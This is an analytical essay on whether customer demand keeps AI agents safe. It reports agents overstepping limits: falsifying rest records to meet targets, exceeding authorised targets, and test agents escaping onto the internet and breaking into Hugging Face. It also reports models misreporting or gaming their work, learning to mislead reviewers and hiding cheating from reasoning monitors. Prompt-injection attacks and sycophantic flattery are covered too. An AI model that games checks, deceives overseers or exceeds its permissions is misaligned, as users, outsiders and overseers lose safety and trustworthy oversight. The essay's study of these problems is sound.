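In each of the benchmark's 40 scenarios, an agent works over several steps in an isolated computer environment with real files. Its target is harmless, and nobody asks it to do anything wrong. For example, an agent that schedules deliveries might have to make 98% of them on time and discover that it can do so only by falsifying the drivers' rest records. Each scenario has one version in which the instructions demand the result and another in which they only tie the agent's performance to it. An agent that falsifies records in the first version may just be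 obeying an order, but that explains the behavior less well in the second.

An early version of the study tested 12 leading models. They broke the rules in anywhere from 1.3% of runs (Claude Opus 4.5) to 71.4% (Gemini 3 Pro Preview), and nine of the 12 fell between 30% and 50%. When the researchers separately asked models to judge what they had done, the models often labelled it unethical, so their failures weren't simply due to ignorance of the rules.

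Both the best and the worst performer were among the most capable models available at the time. Greater ability can help an agent understand what its user would object to, but it also helps the agent find and use the loophole. Which effect matters more seems to depend on how the developer trains the model, as Wang and colleagues also found when they compared companies. The test had only 80 runs (40 scenarios in two versions), so 1.3% is a single violation, and the true rate could easily be several times higher.

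*PropensityBench* tested the effect of pressure by giving agents both a safe and a dangerous tool for the same job, then adding pressures such as a deadline or the threat of losing resources. On average, models chose the dangerous tool in about 19% of cases without pressure and 47% under heavy pressure. An agent that behaves well in a trial without pressure may behave worse when a customer really needs the result.

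Developers seem able to reduce this kind of rule-breaking. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model exceeds its limits when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards OpenAI adds to its products, Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model, did so in none. But OpenAI designed the test around an incident it already knew about, so the results are weaker evidence of how the model behaves in situations nobody has anticipated. Even in a familiar situation, a model with no violations in 100 runs could still have a true violation rate of up to about 3%.

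In the delivery example, an agent that follows the rules will miss the target. A manager who looks only at the punctuality figures will think it is worse than an agent that falsifies the records, at least until an inspector or an accident reveals the falsification. Better training can make the agent choose honestly, but its punctuality figures will still be worse.

### Why prompt injection is hard to prevent

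In all these cases the agent was working for its user, although sometimes badly. In a prompt injection attack, someone puts instructions in a web page the agent will read, to turn it against its user. This can work because a language model receives the user's request and the pages it reads as one long sequence of text, and has to work out from the text itself which instructions to follow. Developers can train the model to favour its user's instructions over those in a web page, but they can't guarantee that it always will.

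An agent that only reads a hostile page can mislead its user. If it can also open private files and send messages, the page's author may be able to make it do both. In *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), Meta advised developers to let an unsupervised agent do at most two of three things: read untrusted content, access private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate with the outside world. The rule is sensible, but an assistant that answers email needs all three, and removing any of them makes it safer but much less useful.

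Training has made models much better at resisting known attacks. The GPT-5.6 system card gives these scores, where higher is better:

| Model | Attacks through connected apps | Attacks through search and other tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.649 | 0.423 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.971 | 0.568 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.998 | 0.697 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.000 | No score given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.000 | 0.910 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.000 | 0.946 |
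| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.999 | 0.897 |

Each generation was more capable than the last and harder to trick, which fits Altman's view. This pattern is weaker within the GPT-5.6 family, where the cheaper Terra resisted attacks through search and tools slightly better than the flagship Sol. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust than Sol.

Agents are still more exposed than chatbots. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 rarely worked directly through the chat but succeeded more often through tools and outside content, which agents use constantly.

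A defence that scores well against known attacks may also fail once attackers adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. In the original evaluations, almost no attacks succeeded against most of these defences. When the researchers designed attacks for each defence, more than 90% succeeded against most of them. Persistence also helps attackers, since someone who makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

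### CaMeL and what it costs

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich present CaMeL, a system that keeps the user's instructions apart from everything else the agent reads, so it doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

Suppose a woman asks her agent to find her train ticket in her email and send it to her sister. One model receives only this request and writes a short program that searches the mailbox for the ticket, looks up the sister's address, and sends the ticket there. A second model reads the emails and extracts details such as the departure time, but it can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of information came from. Before each action, it checks that record against rules, which might forbid sending a private document to an address that came from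 a stranger's email.

A hidden instruction in one of the emails can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never read the email. It might still corrupt a detail, such as the departure time, and the agent would then pass on false information. If the false detail were an address, the rules should catch it, or the system could ask the user to approve the action. CaMeL therefore guarantees only that the agent follows the rules, not that everything it reads is true or that the rules are good.

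The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 realistic tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel. An agent completed 84% of the tasks without the defence and 77% with it, a drop of about one-twelfth. The agent with CaMeL also typically used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes each task more expensive.

For an agent with access to a bank account, a firm guarantee could be worth a drop of seven percentage points in tasks completed. The first version of CaMeL, published three months earlier, completed only 67% of tasks, so some of that version's loss came from early design choices and not from the basic idea. But even an excellent version would have trouble with a request such as "do what the organiser's email asks", because the user wants the email's text to determine what the agent does next, and CaMeL prevents that.

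Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims to have solved prompt injection. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI compared it to scams and said it was unlikely ever to be fully "solved". In *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* (2025), Anthropic reported that about 1% of its own automated attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in a web browser. It called even that rate a meaningful risk and said no browser agent was immune. OpenAI was similarly cautious about its Dots agents in December 2026, which suggests its view hasn't changed, although its models have become much harder to trick.

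The comparison with scams is fair for an agent that has to judge each message, because attackers can keep inventing better lies. It is less convincing for narrow tasks, since an agent that can only read and display a calendar can't be tricked into sending money.

### Which conflicts would remain with a perfect agent?

Some of these trade-offs could disappear as engineering improves. We can identify them by imagining an agent that never misunderstands what it reads and never makes mistakes. It would report its work truthfully and wouldn't give up on a task it could properly finish. If it could also recognise every attack, it wouldn't need CaMeL's extra tokens. Nobody knows how to build such an agent, but developers can get closer to it, and GPT-6 Astra suggests that they sometimes do so while making the model more capable.

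Even this agent would lack information that only its user has. If she mistypes the names of three virtual machines she wants deleted, it can guess which ones she meant or wait for her answer. Suppose it is 95% sure, a wrong deletion would cost her $2,000, and waiting until morning would cost her $20. Guessing has an expected cost of $100, so the agent should wait. If backups reduced the cost of a wrong deletion to $100, the expected cost of guessing would fall to $5, and the agent should go ahead, even though it would be no surer which machines she meant. Better engineering can therefore reduce the cost of a built-in conflict between safety and usefulness even when it can't remove the conflict.

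Even a perfect agent couldn't meet a target that requires breaking a rule. It could only report the conflict and let someone choose between the target and the rule. Following instructions from a stranger's email raises a similar problem, because the user can't give the stranger some control over the agent and also keep all of it herself. She can limit the damage by specifying what the stranger may decide, such as the time of a meeting but not a payment.

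Developers have to choose what the agent does when the user hasn't decided. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. The document now treats faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, though OpenAI says current models don't fully live up to it yet (CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*). The revision also made the principle that a model should control and communicate its side effects a user-level one, which means that a user can explicitly override it (thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). A user with a deadline can therefore tell the agent to be less careful about side effects and get on with the job.

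## Which harms do users fail to notice, or even prefer?

A user who tells her agent to worry less about side effects at least knows what she has chosen. Customers can push developers towards safety only if they notice a fault and object to it, as they would if an agent emptied their bank account. But some faults please users and others leave no sign they could recognise, so few customers will leave because of either kind.

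### The update that flattered people

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that when a user posed as someone with an eating disorder and asked for affirmations in praise of hunger, ChatGPT supplied them.

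When OpenAI trains a model by reinforcement learning, it combines several scores, called reward signals, for each answer. For this update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A modest increase in the weight given to users' ratings can be enough to make a model flatter users. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9, respectively. If users' ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Two changes that each add 20 percentage points to that share would look harmless in separate tests but produce a flattering model when combined.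 OpenAI says its own changes had looked beneficial individually.

The finished model did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version and OpenAI looked at their ratings and usage. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Although OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, the company had no release test for it. OpenAI went with its users' approval over its testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

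By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the model. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the model's previous version, and the process took about 24 hours.

OpenAI quickly withdrew the update in response to users' complaints, which is some evidence for the market claim. But OpenAI had released it because users approved of it. The two reactions are compatible, because people shared the most absurd replies online, and flattery is easier to recognise in somebody else's conversation.

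OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when A/B tests look good. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. The added weight on long-term satisfaction will help only if people eventually tire of flattery.

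### Do people prefer a flatterer?

Experiments suggest that many users prefer sycophantic chatbots despite their harmful effects. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 1,604 people in two experiments about personal conflicts. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic version came away more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A developer that chose between the two versions by customer ratings would therefore pick the sycophantic one.

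In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found much the same for politics among 3,285 participants. People preferred chatbots that agreed with them, and tended to see them as unbiased and the ones that disagreed as biased. So users may like sycophancy partly because they don't recognise it as a fault.

However, flattery can also make users trust a chatbot less. In Carro's *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), some of the 100 participants used a chatbot that agreed with whatever answer they suggested to factual questions. They trusted it less than the others trusted an ordinary chatbot. They could check the facts and see that it was wrong, whereas nobody can look up who was right in a quarrel with a sister. This suggests that users lose trust in a flattering chatbot mainly when they can verify its errors.

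Some people also became attached to the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had restored. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. By January 2026, OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, though given ChatGPT's size that could be hundreds of thousands of people.

Companion products, such as Replika and Character.AI, sell a relationship. Their makers have a reason to encourage dependence, because customers who feel they can't do without their companion use it more and keep paying. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 conversations in which users of six popular companion apps said goodbye. In more than a third of them, the app tried to keep the user from leaving, for example by making her feel guilty. In experiments with 3,300 US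 adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times.

The people who stayed did so out of curiosity or anger rather than greater enjoyment, and the more needy or coercive replies also made them more likely to say they would quit the app. Users seem to notice and dislike crude manipulation, which gives developers some reason to avoid it. But a developer that measures success by minutes of use would see only the increase in use.

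It is harder to establish whether heavy use harms people. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it by the end. The researchers randomly assigned the style of chatbot and the kind of conversation, but participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may have talked more. Nor can we tell from daily use alone whether a companion helps or harms its users. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, after lawsuits by parents and pressure from regulators, and there is little sign that its teenage users had asked for this.

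### When an agent turns against its user

People can also miss harms that they would mind. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice when an attacker has turned their agent against them. They recruited 303 people online, most of whom used AI daily or frequently, and gave each person three of nine tasks in a simulated workplace. In one task, participants had to choose the best job candidate with an agent's help, but hidden text in a CV changed the agent's ranking. In another, a malicious email made the agent leak private information and delete the evidence.

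Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed anything unusual, and Li and colleagues counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. They also compared three kinds of warning: 8.6% of participants noticed with a notice shown once at the start, 20.0% with a small reminder beside every answer, and 25.0% with the strongest warning, a dialog that stopped people when the agent's output was suspicious.

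| Task | Noticed, with one notice at the start | Noticed, with an interrupting dialog |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 8.6% | 25.0% |
| Writing a cover letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Searching the web | 9.8% | 50% |
| Answering email | 9.3% | 15% |
| Choosing transport for a trip | 7.9% | 15% |

The warning dialog helped most where checking was easy. A strange cover letter is obvious on a second look, while checking a travel recommendation means redoing much of the search. The results are still rather discouraging, because the dialog depends on the system having already detected something suspicious, and even with that help people missed about three-quarters of the attacks.

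Before the experiment, 75.3% of participants felt confident that they could spot problems with AI, but their confidence made no significant difference to how often they spotted them. Some people who missed an attack trusted agents more afterwards, especially those who had seen the stronger warnings. One participant, an IT professional, said the alert had improved "my overall sense of safety". A safety feature can therefore increase users' trust even when it fails to protect them.

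The exact percentages may not be reliable. The study's text describes three groups of about 100 people, but its tables give 183, 60 and 60, which makes the comparison between warnings less certain. The 8.6% is probably a rate per task, since 85 of the 303 people noticed at least one attack. Some of them may have noticed only an ordinary mistake, because Li and colleagues report a rate of just 2.7% for correctly identifying an attack. The participants also had none of their own money or data at stake. Li and colleagues emphasise that technical experts did worse than other people, but with the one-off notice the rates were 6.8% and 9.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

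### Who does Muse work for?

In the travel task, the attacker had altered one of the agent's tools to inflate a competitor's price and steer the user to a preferred company. A maker that earns money from what users buy could have its agent steer them without any hacking.

Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2026 that Meta expects to profit from Muse "by taking a small fee from transactions" (International Business Times Australia, *Meta Takes Muse AI Agent to 200 Million Small Businesses*). The merchant would pay the fee (Digiday, *Imagining the ad business hiding inside Meta’s Muse*). Zuckerberg also expects Muse to earn more than the several hundred dollars a year that Meta's existing apps earn per American user (Engadget). At a hypothetical 3% fee, Meta would need 50 purchases at Muse's average of $200 to earn $300 from fees alone.

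Azhar (2026) likes to book flights directly with the airline, but Meta has a partnership with the travel agency Expedia, which he says pays Meta a fee. In *Your agent, whose interests?*, he calls the fee "a big problem" and argues that a butler can't be loyal to two masters and "will follow the coin".

Suppose Muse finds two equally good hotel rooms, one for $200 from a site that pays Meta 3% and one for $190 from a site that pays nothing. If Muse recommends the first and the user books it, Meta earns $6 and she pays $10 more than she had to. She will probably approve the booking, because the room suits her and the price is the one she was shown. Having to approve purchases lets her reject a room she doesn't want, but she still won't know that Muse left out a cheaper one.

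Meta's reply covers data and control. In *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta says Muse doesn't share people's conversations with its ad systems and keeps a complete record of what it has done. Vishal Shah, who leads Meta's AI products, adds in The Indian Express' *‘User should always be in control’* (2026) that purchases will always require explicit approval. Digiday reports that Meta also says Muse carries no ads. If Meta keeps these promises, they rule out unauthorised purchases and the most obvious uses of private data for advertising, but a fee could still influence which room Muse recommends.

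Meta's incentives depend largely on how it designs the fee. If every merchant paid the same percentage, Meta would gain nothing by favouring one shop over another that charged the same price, but it would still earn more when people bought more expensive products and nothing when they decided not to buy. Dina Powell McCormick, Meta's president, has suggested taking a fee when Muse saves people money. That would bring Meta's interests closer to the user's, provided Muse didn't exaggerate the savings.

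There is some evidence that Muse narrows the choice in ways its users can't see, though no good evidence yet that it favours shops that pay. *Meta's shopping agent must fill its top 5 picks with well-known merchants* (Rijo, 2026) describes what appears to be a file of Muse's shopping instructions. The file limits Muse to three web stores per request and requires its top five picks to come from well-known merchants. *Meta Muse shortlist rules compress discovery* (Neely, 2026) adds that Muse discards listings priced far below the norm. These rules may well protect people from scams, but they would also hide an honest new shop trying to compete on price. Profound, which says it extracted the file in September, sells software that tracks how agents treat brands. It warns that the rules may have changed since.

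A shop can also steer an agent that has no conflict of interest. Muse has been able to shop at Walmart since 24 November, but it chooses from products that Walmart selects. According to Search Engine Journal's *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It*, Walmart hasn't said how it ranks these products or whether any are paid placements. The article also tested nine AI models, not including Muse, on product lists that contained an obviously fake bargain. The models bought it 65% of the time when it was listed first and 34% when it was listed anywhere else.

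*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) proposes giving people agents that they control and that run on models platforms don't own. Such an agent would earn no commission, but its user still couldn't tell whether a shop had listed its most profitable product first.

Muse's use of data is similarly hard to judge from outside. According to Zetik's *Meta's Muse Draws Privacy Criticism After 900,000 Downloads in 1 Week* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report, Meta trains its models on people's interactions with Muse unless they opt out. Meta says it sanitises the data, and it has promised a version of Muse that encrypts everything with a key only the user holds, so that Meta couldn't read it. But a user who never opens the settings sees the same helpful agent whether or not Meta trains on her messages, and she can't check how well Meta sanitises them.

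### Quality that buyers can't judge

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), George Akerlof explained how good products can disappear when buyers can't tell them from bad ones. Suppose a careful agent costs $25 a month to provide and is worth $30 to a user, while a careless one costs $10 and is worth $15 (invented numbers). If half of all agents are careful and nobody can tell which, a buyer will pay at most the average value, $22.50. Careful developers lose money at that price and leave, and then buyers will pay at most $15 because they know the remaining agents are careless. Careful developers can stay only if at least two-thirds of agents are careful, since that raises the average value to at least $25.

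Akerlof's main example was the used car, whose faults its new owner eventually discovers. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), Darby and Karni described "credence" qualities, which buyers can't judge even after using the product. A patient whose surgeon has removed her appendix feels the same whether or not it was diseased. The problem is worst when the same expert makes the diagnosis and sells the remedy, like a mechanic who says the car needs a new gearbox. Muse would be in a similar position if it recommended a product and Meta earned a fee when people bought it.

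Darby and Karni thought that reputation and repeat business would limit this kind of fraud but not eliminate it. Refunds help even less, because customers don't claim them for losses they haven't noticed.

Developers could publish their safety test results so that buyers don't have to rely on their own experience, but few do. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects public information about 30 prominent agents. The developers of 25 disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no public information about testing by outsiders. Of the 13 most autonomous agents, only four came with any safety evaluation of the agent itself. Some developers may have run good tests and kept the results private, and the index predates both Muse and Dots. But a developer gets little credit for thorough testing if buyers can't see the results.

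### What training on approval may teach

Developers have the same difficulty as buyers when they train a model on people's judgements, because the training can reward only what the judges see. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that machine learning would make people much better at getting what they can measure, and that this could crowd out what they actually want. For example, it is easier to train a model to persuade people than to help them find out what is true. He also worried that training might produce systems that seek influence and behave well to gain it. Removing the systems that get caught would then leave those that are better at hiding their aim.

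Ajeya Cotra developed this into a detailed scenario in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). In her scenario, a company trains a highly capable model on a wide range of tasks and rewards whatever human reviewers rate highly. The reviewers sometimes make mistakes, so an honest answer can score lower than a deceptive one. They penalise the deception they catch, which may make the model honest or may teach it to deceive only when nobody will find out.

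A small example shows why the second outcome can score better. Suppose a model can cheat on any of ten tasks, and its reviewers can detect cheating on eight of them. An honest attempt earns half a point on average, undetected cheating earns one point, and detected cheating loses one.

| What the model does | Points over ten tasks | Cheating the reviewers see |
|---|---|---|
| Always cheats | −6 | 8 tasks |
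| Never cheats | 5 | None |
| Cheats only on the two tasks where they can't detect it | 6 | None |

Training would quickly eliminate the model that always cheats. The only difference reviewers can see between the other two is that the one that cheats selectively gets better results, so they would prefer it. Customers who see only what the reviewers saw would prefer it too.

The scenario depends on the model recognising which tasks its reviewers can't check, and on training not producing honesty instead, even though honesty might be a simpler habit for it to produce. Cotra also assumed that the company would take only basic precautions, hence "without specific countermeasures" in her title. Flattery is a much milder problem than an AI takeover, and evidence that chatbots flatter users doesn't establish that a takeover is likely.

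Some experiments support the argument about reviewers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models on human approval and then had people with limited time judge their answers. Although nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone, the training made them more convincing without making them correct more often. The rate at which people mistook wrong answers for right ones rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 points on programming tasks.

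### Can anyone else find the hidden faults?

A defender of the market claim can reply that users don't have to find every fault themselves. Few people can test a car's brakes at high speed, but engineers and journalists can, and carmakers fear what they will report. Monitoring and audits could expose agents' faults in the same way.

Monitoring does catch faults that customers might miss. OpenAI's internal tests found GPT-6.1 Astra's false reports before anyone outside the company could rely on them. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, used a second AI model to look for cheating in coding tasks. It caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the first model's written reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers penalised the first model for thoughts that revealed an intention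 to cheat, it learned to cheat without writing them down. This is close to what Cotra feared, although in a narrow setting. It suggests that developers should keep some of their monitoring out of training, even though training against it would make the model look better.

Audits can work too, if the auditors have enough access. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that scored its answers, and to conceal this. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model as a customer or journalist would, failed. One exercise with one model can't show how often audits succeed, but it is a reason to doubt that product reviews can replace audits with more access to the model.

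Outsiders get such access mainly when a developer agrees to it. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority says it suggested testing Muse jointly before the British launch on 24 November and that Meta declined, according to Media Drum World's *Meta's Muse AI shopper* (2026). The regulator's head of innovation said such tests take weeks or months to plan and that Meta had told the regulator about the launch only the month before. Meta says it has "engaged constructively" with regulators.

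Other British regulators got further. Meta made its terms fairer after talks with the Competition and Markets Authority, whose chief executive said the authority still had to examine how Muse works in practice (LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant*). Meta also agreed to a voluntary reporting scheme with the data protection regulator. The Competition and Markets Authority's *CMA statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) says that companies must not omit key information from what they tell consumers. A fee that influenced Muse's recommendations would presumably count as key information.

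The press has also uncovered some faults. Reuters reported that Meta employees raised concerns about Muse, which once sent a message containing random bank balances (The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* (2026)). Meta replied that internal testing lets it add protections before release, and most of the problems apparently came from a bug that it has since fixed. Reputation probably helped here, but only because employees noticed the faults and somebody told a reporter.

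Biased recommendations would be easier to investigate from outside than hidden goals in a model. Testers could give Muse thousands of identical shopping requests, count how often it chose shops that pay Meta, and check whether those shops' prices and quality justified choosing them that often. They would need to know which shops pay and how much, which Meta could publish.

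## Does the customer's trust protect anyone else?

When Muse leaves out a cheaper hotel room, its user loses money, and she could switch to another agent if she found out. But an agent can also harm people who never chose it. Suppose a florist asks her agent to find customers before Mother's Day, and it emails 20,000 strangers, which brings her $300 in profit. Each stranger spends about five seconds deleting the email. That adds up to nearly 28 hours, or about $556 if their time is worth $20 an hour (all invented numbers). The florist is pleased and may well recommend the agent to a friend.

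Economists call the strangers' loss an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. The shopkeeper's sum leaves this cost out because she doesn't pay it. It can be added like this:

*value to everyone = net value to the user − expected loss to other people*

The florist gains $300 from her emails, but they cost other people $556, for a net loss of $256. She decides based on her own gain, and the developer earns its money from her. If the developer stopped its agent from sending spam, it would take $300 from a customer to protect people who pay it nothing. Her trust gives the developer no direct reason to do that, and if a rival's agent would send the emails, the developer has a reason not to.

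An agent might also break into another firm's system to finish a task. If a user asks when her parcel will arrive, the agent might log in to the courier's system with a password it found online. She gets her answer, but she has more reason to object than the florist did, because the courier could sue her and an agent that ignores a courier's limits may ignore hers too. Developers that train agents not to do this to please customers will protect outsiders as well. The same training won't prevent the spam, because in that case the agent did what its user wanted.

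A developer still has indirect reasons to protect outsiders. Harming them could damage its reputation, bring lawsuits or regulatory action, and lead its own staff and investors to object. How much these reasons matter depends partly on how the harm is spread. A company whose servers an agent has broken into knows what it lost and whom to blame, so it is more likely to sue than people who each lose three cents' worth of time.

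### What the attack on Hugging Face cost OpenAI

In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to complete the test. Unlike the florist, OpenAI hadn't wanted this, but most of the known harm still fell on outsiders. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the agents accessed five customer datasets that seemed connected to security tests, and Hugging Face found no effect on its other customers' models or data. Hugging Face had to reconstruct about 17,600 actions to establish that.

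OpenAI says the attack didn't affect its own customers' data or its commercial services (SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* (2026)). A ChatGPT subscriber who judged the company only by her own experience would therefore have had no reason to cancel. Later incidents may have affected users, since Florida's attorney general says OpenAI's agents also leaked images from ChatGPT users and posted them online (National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026)).

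The attack did slow OpenAI down. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company says that for two weeks it paused the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release, and that it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. According to its updates on the incident (OpenAI, 2026), it also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to review what had happened. These steps required time and money, but OpenAI took them without any visible loss of customers.

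Hugging Face could have sued OpenAI, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked for the full records of what the agents did and $100 million worth of computing power for people building cyber defences (Jacobs, 2026, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*). The $100 million is about 1% of what OpenAI earned in the quarter of the attack. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request when Jacobs wrote. A victim may have good reasons to prefer cooperation, but private lawsuits then put less pressure on the developer.

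Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI, accusing it of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making" (Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*). The agents attacked Hugging Face, but LASST argues that the attack harmed it too, because it had to divert staff and money to educating regulators and the public (The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". If the court finds that LASST's own loss doesn't entitle it to sue, the case could end without a ruling on whether OpenAI was careless.

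Governments can act without a complaint from a victim. In August, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). On 30 September, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The FTC investigation is weaker evidence than it might seem that harming outsiders brings in regulators, because it began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack (NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*), and Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, describes it as an inquiry into risks to consumers.

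California's lawsuit of 16 November concerns outsiders much more directly. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that people who use connected computers should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' experiments, which is close to a definition of an externality. It says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI had made only 27 of these incidents public. Not all of the incidents were successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations.

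California Attorney General Rob Bonta blames a culture at OpenAI that puts growth and rapid development before safety (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). If he is right, customers contributed to the problem by rewarding the speed that led to the attack. OpenAI replies that Bonta has singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). Anthropic and Google have disclosed similar incidents. But if every lab has the problem, there is reason to doubt that competition for customers prevents it.

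Staff can object to harms that customers never see. California's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of a "meaningful risk" that rapid progress will lead to an irreversible loss of control. A company that needs scarce researchers has to take such warnings seriously, although employees who own shares also gain from its growth.

Investors seem to care about outsiders mainly when harming them could become expensive. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing warned of "unknown legal risks" from rogue agents, according to an NDTV Profit headline. OpenAI was negotiating a fundraising round in October that could value it at about $1.4 trillion (Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026)), so the attack had hardly scared investors away.

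### Did customers leave?

OpenAI's sales appear to have risen sharply after the attack. News reports put its annualised revenue at over $40 billion in mid-August and, citing unnamed sources, near $70 billion in late September. That would be a rise of up to 75% in about six weeks.

The $70 billion figure had been adjusted upwards so that investors could compare OpenAI's revenue with Anthropic's, according to Mills (2026) in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. If a customer buys $100 of AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic can count the whole $100 as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of certain partner sales. By OpenAI's own method, its revenue was about $50 billion. Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*, which relays a Financial Times report, indicates that the August figure of $40 billion may have been adjusted too, so comparing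 it with September's $50 billion may also mix two methods.

Quarterly revenue is a better guide. OpenAI's rose about 49%, from $6.7 billion in the second quarter to $10 billion in the third, and Anthropic's rose about 48%, from $11.5 billion to $17 billion. (The second-quarter figures come from Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026), and the third-quarter figures from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).) PYMNTS also reports that the number of paying ChatGPT customers increased slightly, to about 100 million. If many customers had left OpenAI because of the attack, its revenue would probably have grown more slowly than that of Anthropic, its main rival.

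This is decent evidence against a mass departure, but it can't show that the attack had no effect, because nobody knows how fast OpenAI would have grown without it. If sales would have grown 60%, the attack cost OpenAI about $700 million that quarter, and the published total would still look excellent. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* credits the increase to newer models and business products, which could have brought in more money than worried customers took away.

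Anthropic is also an imperfect comparison. It had disclosed break-ins by its own models, so a company worried about rogue agents had no obviously safer large supplier to move to. Many businesses also buy software on annual contracts, so one that renewed in June might still be paying the following May even if it was appalled in July.

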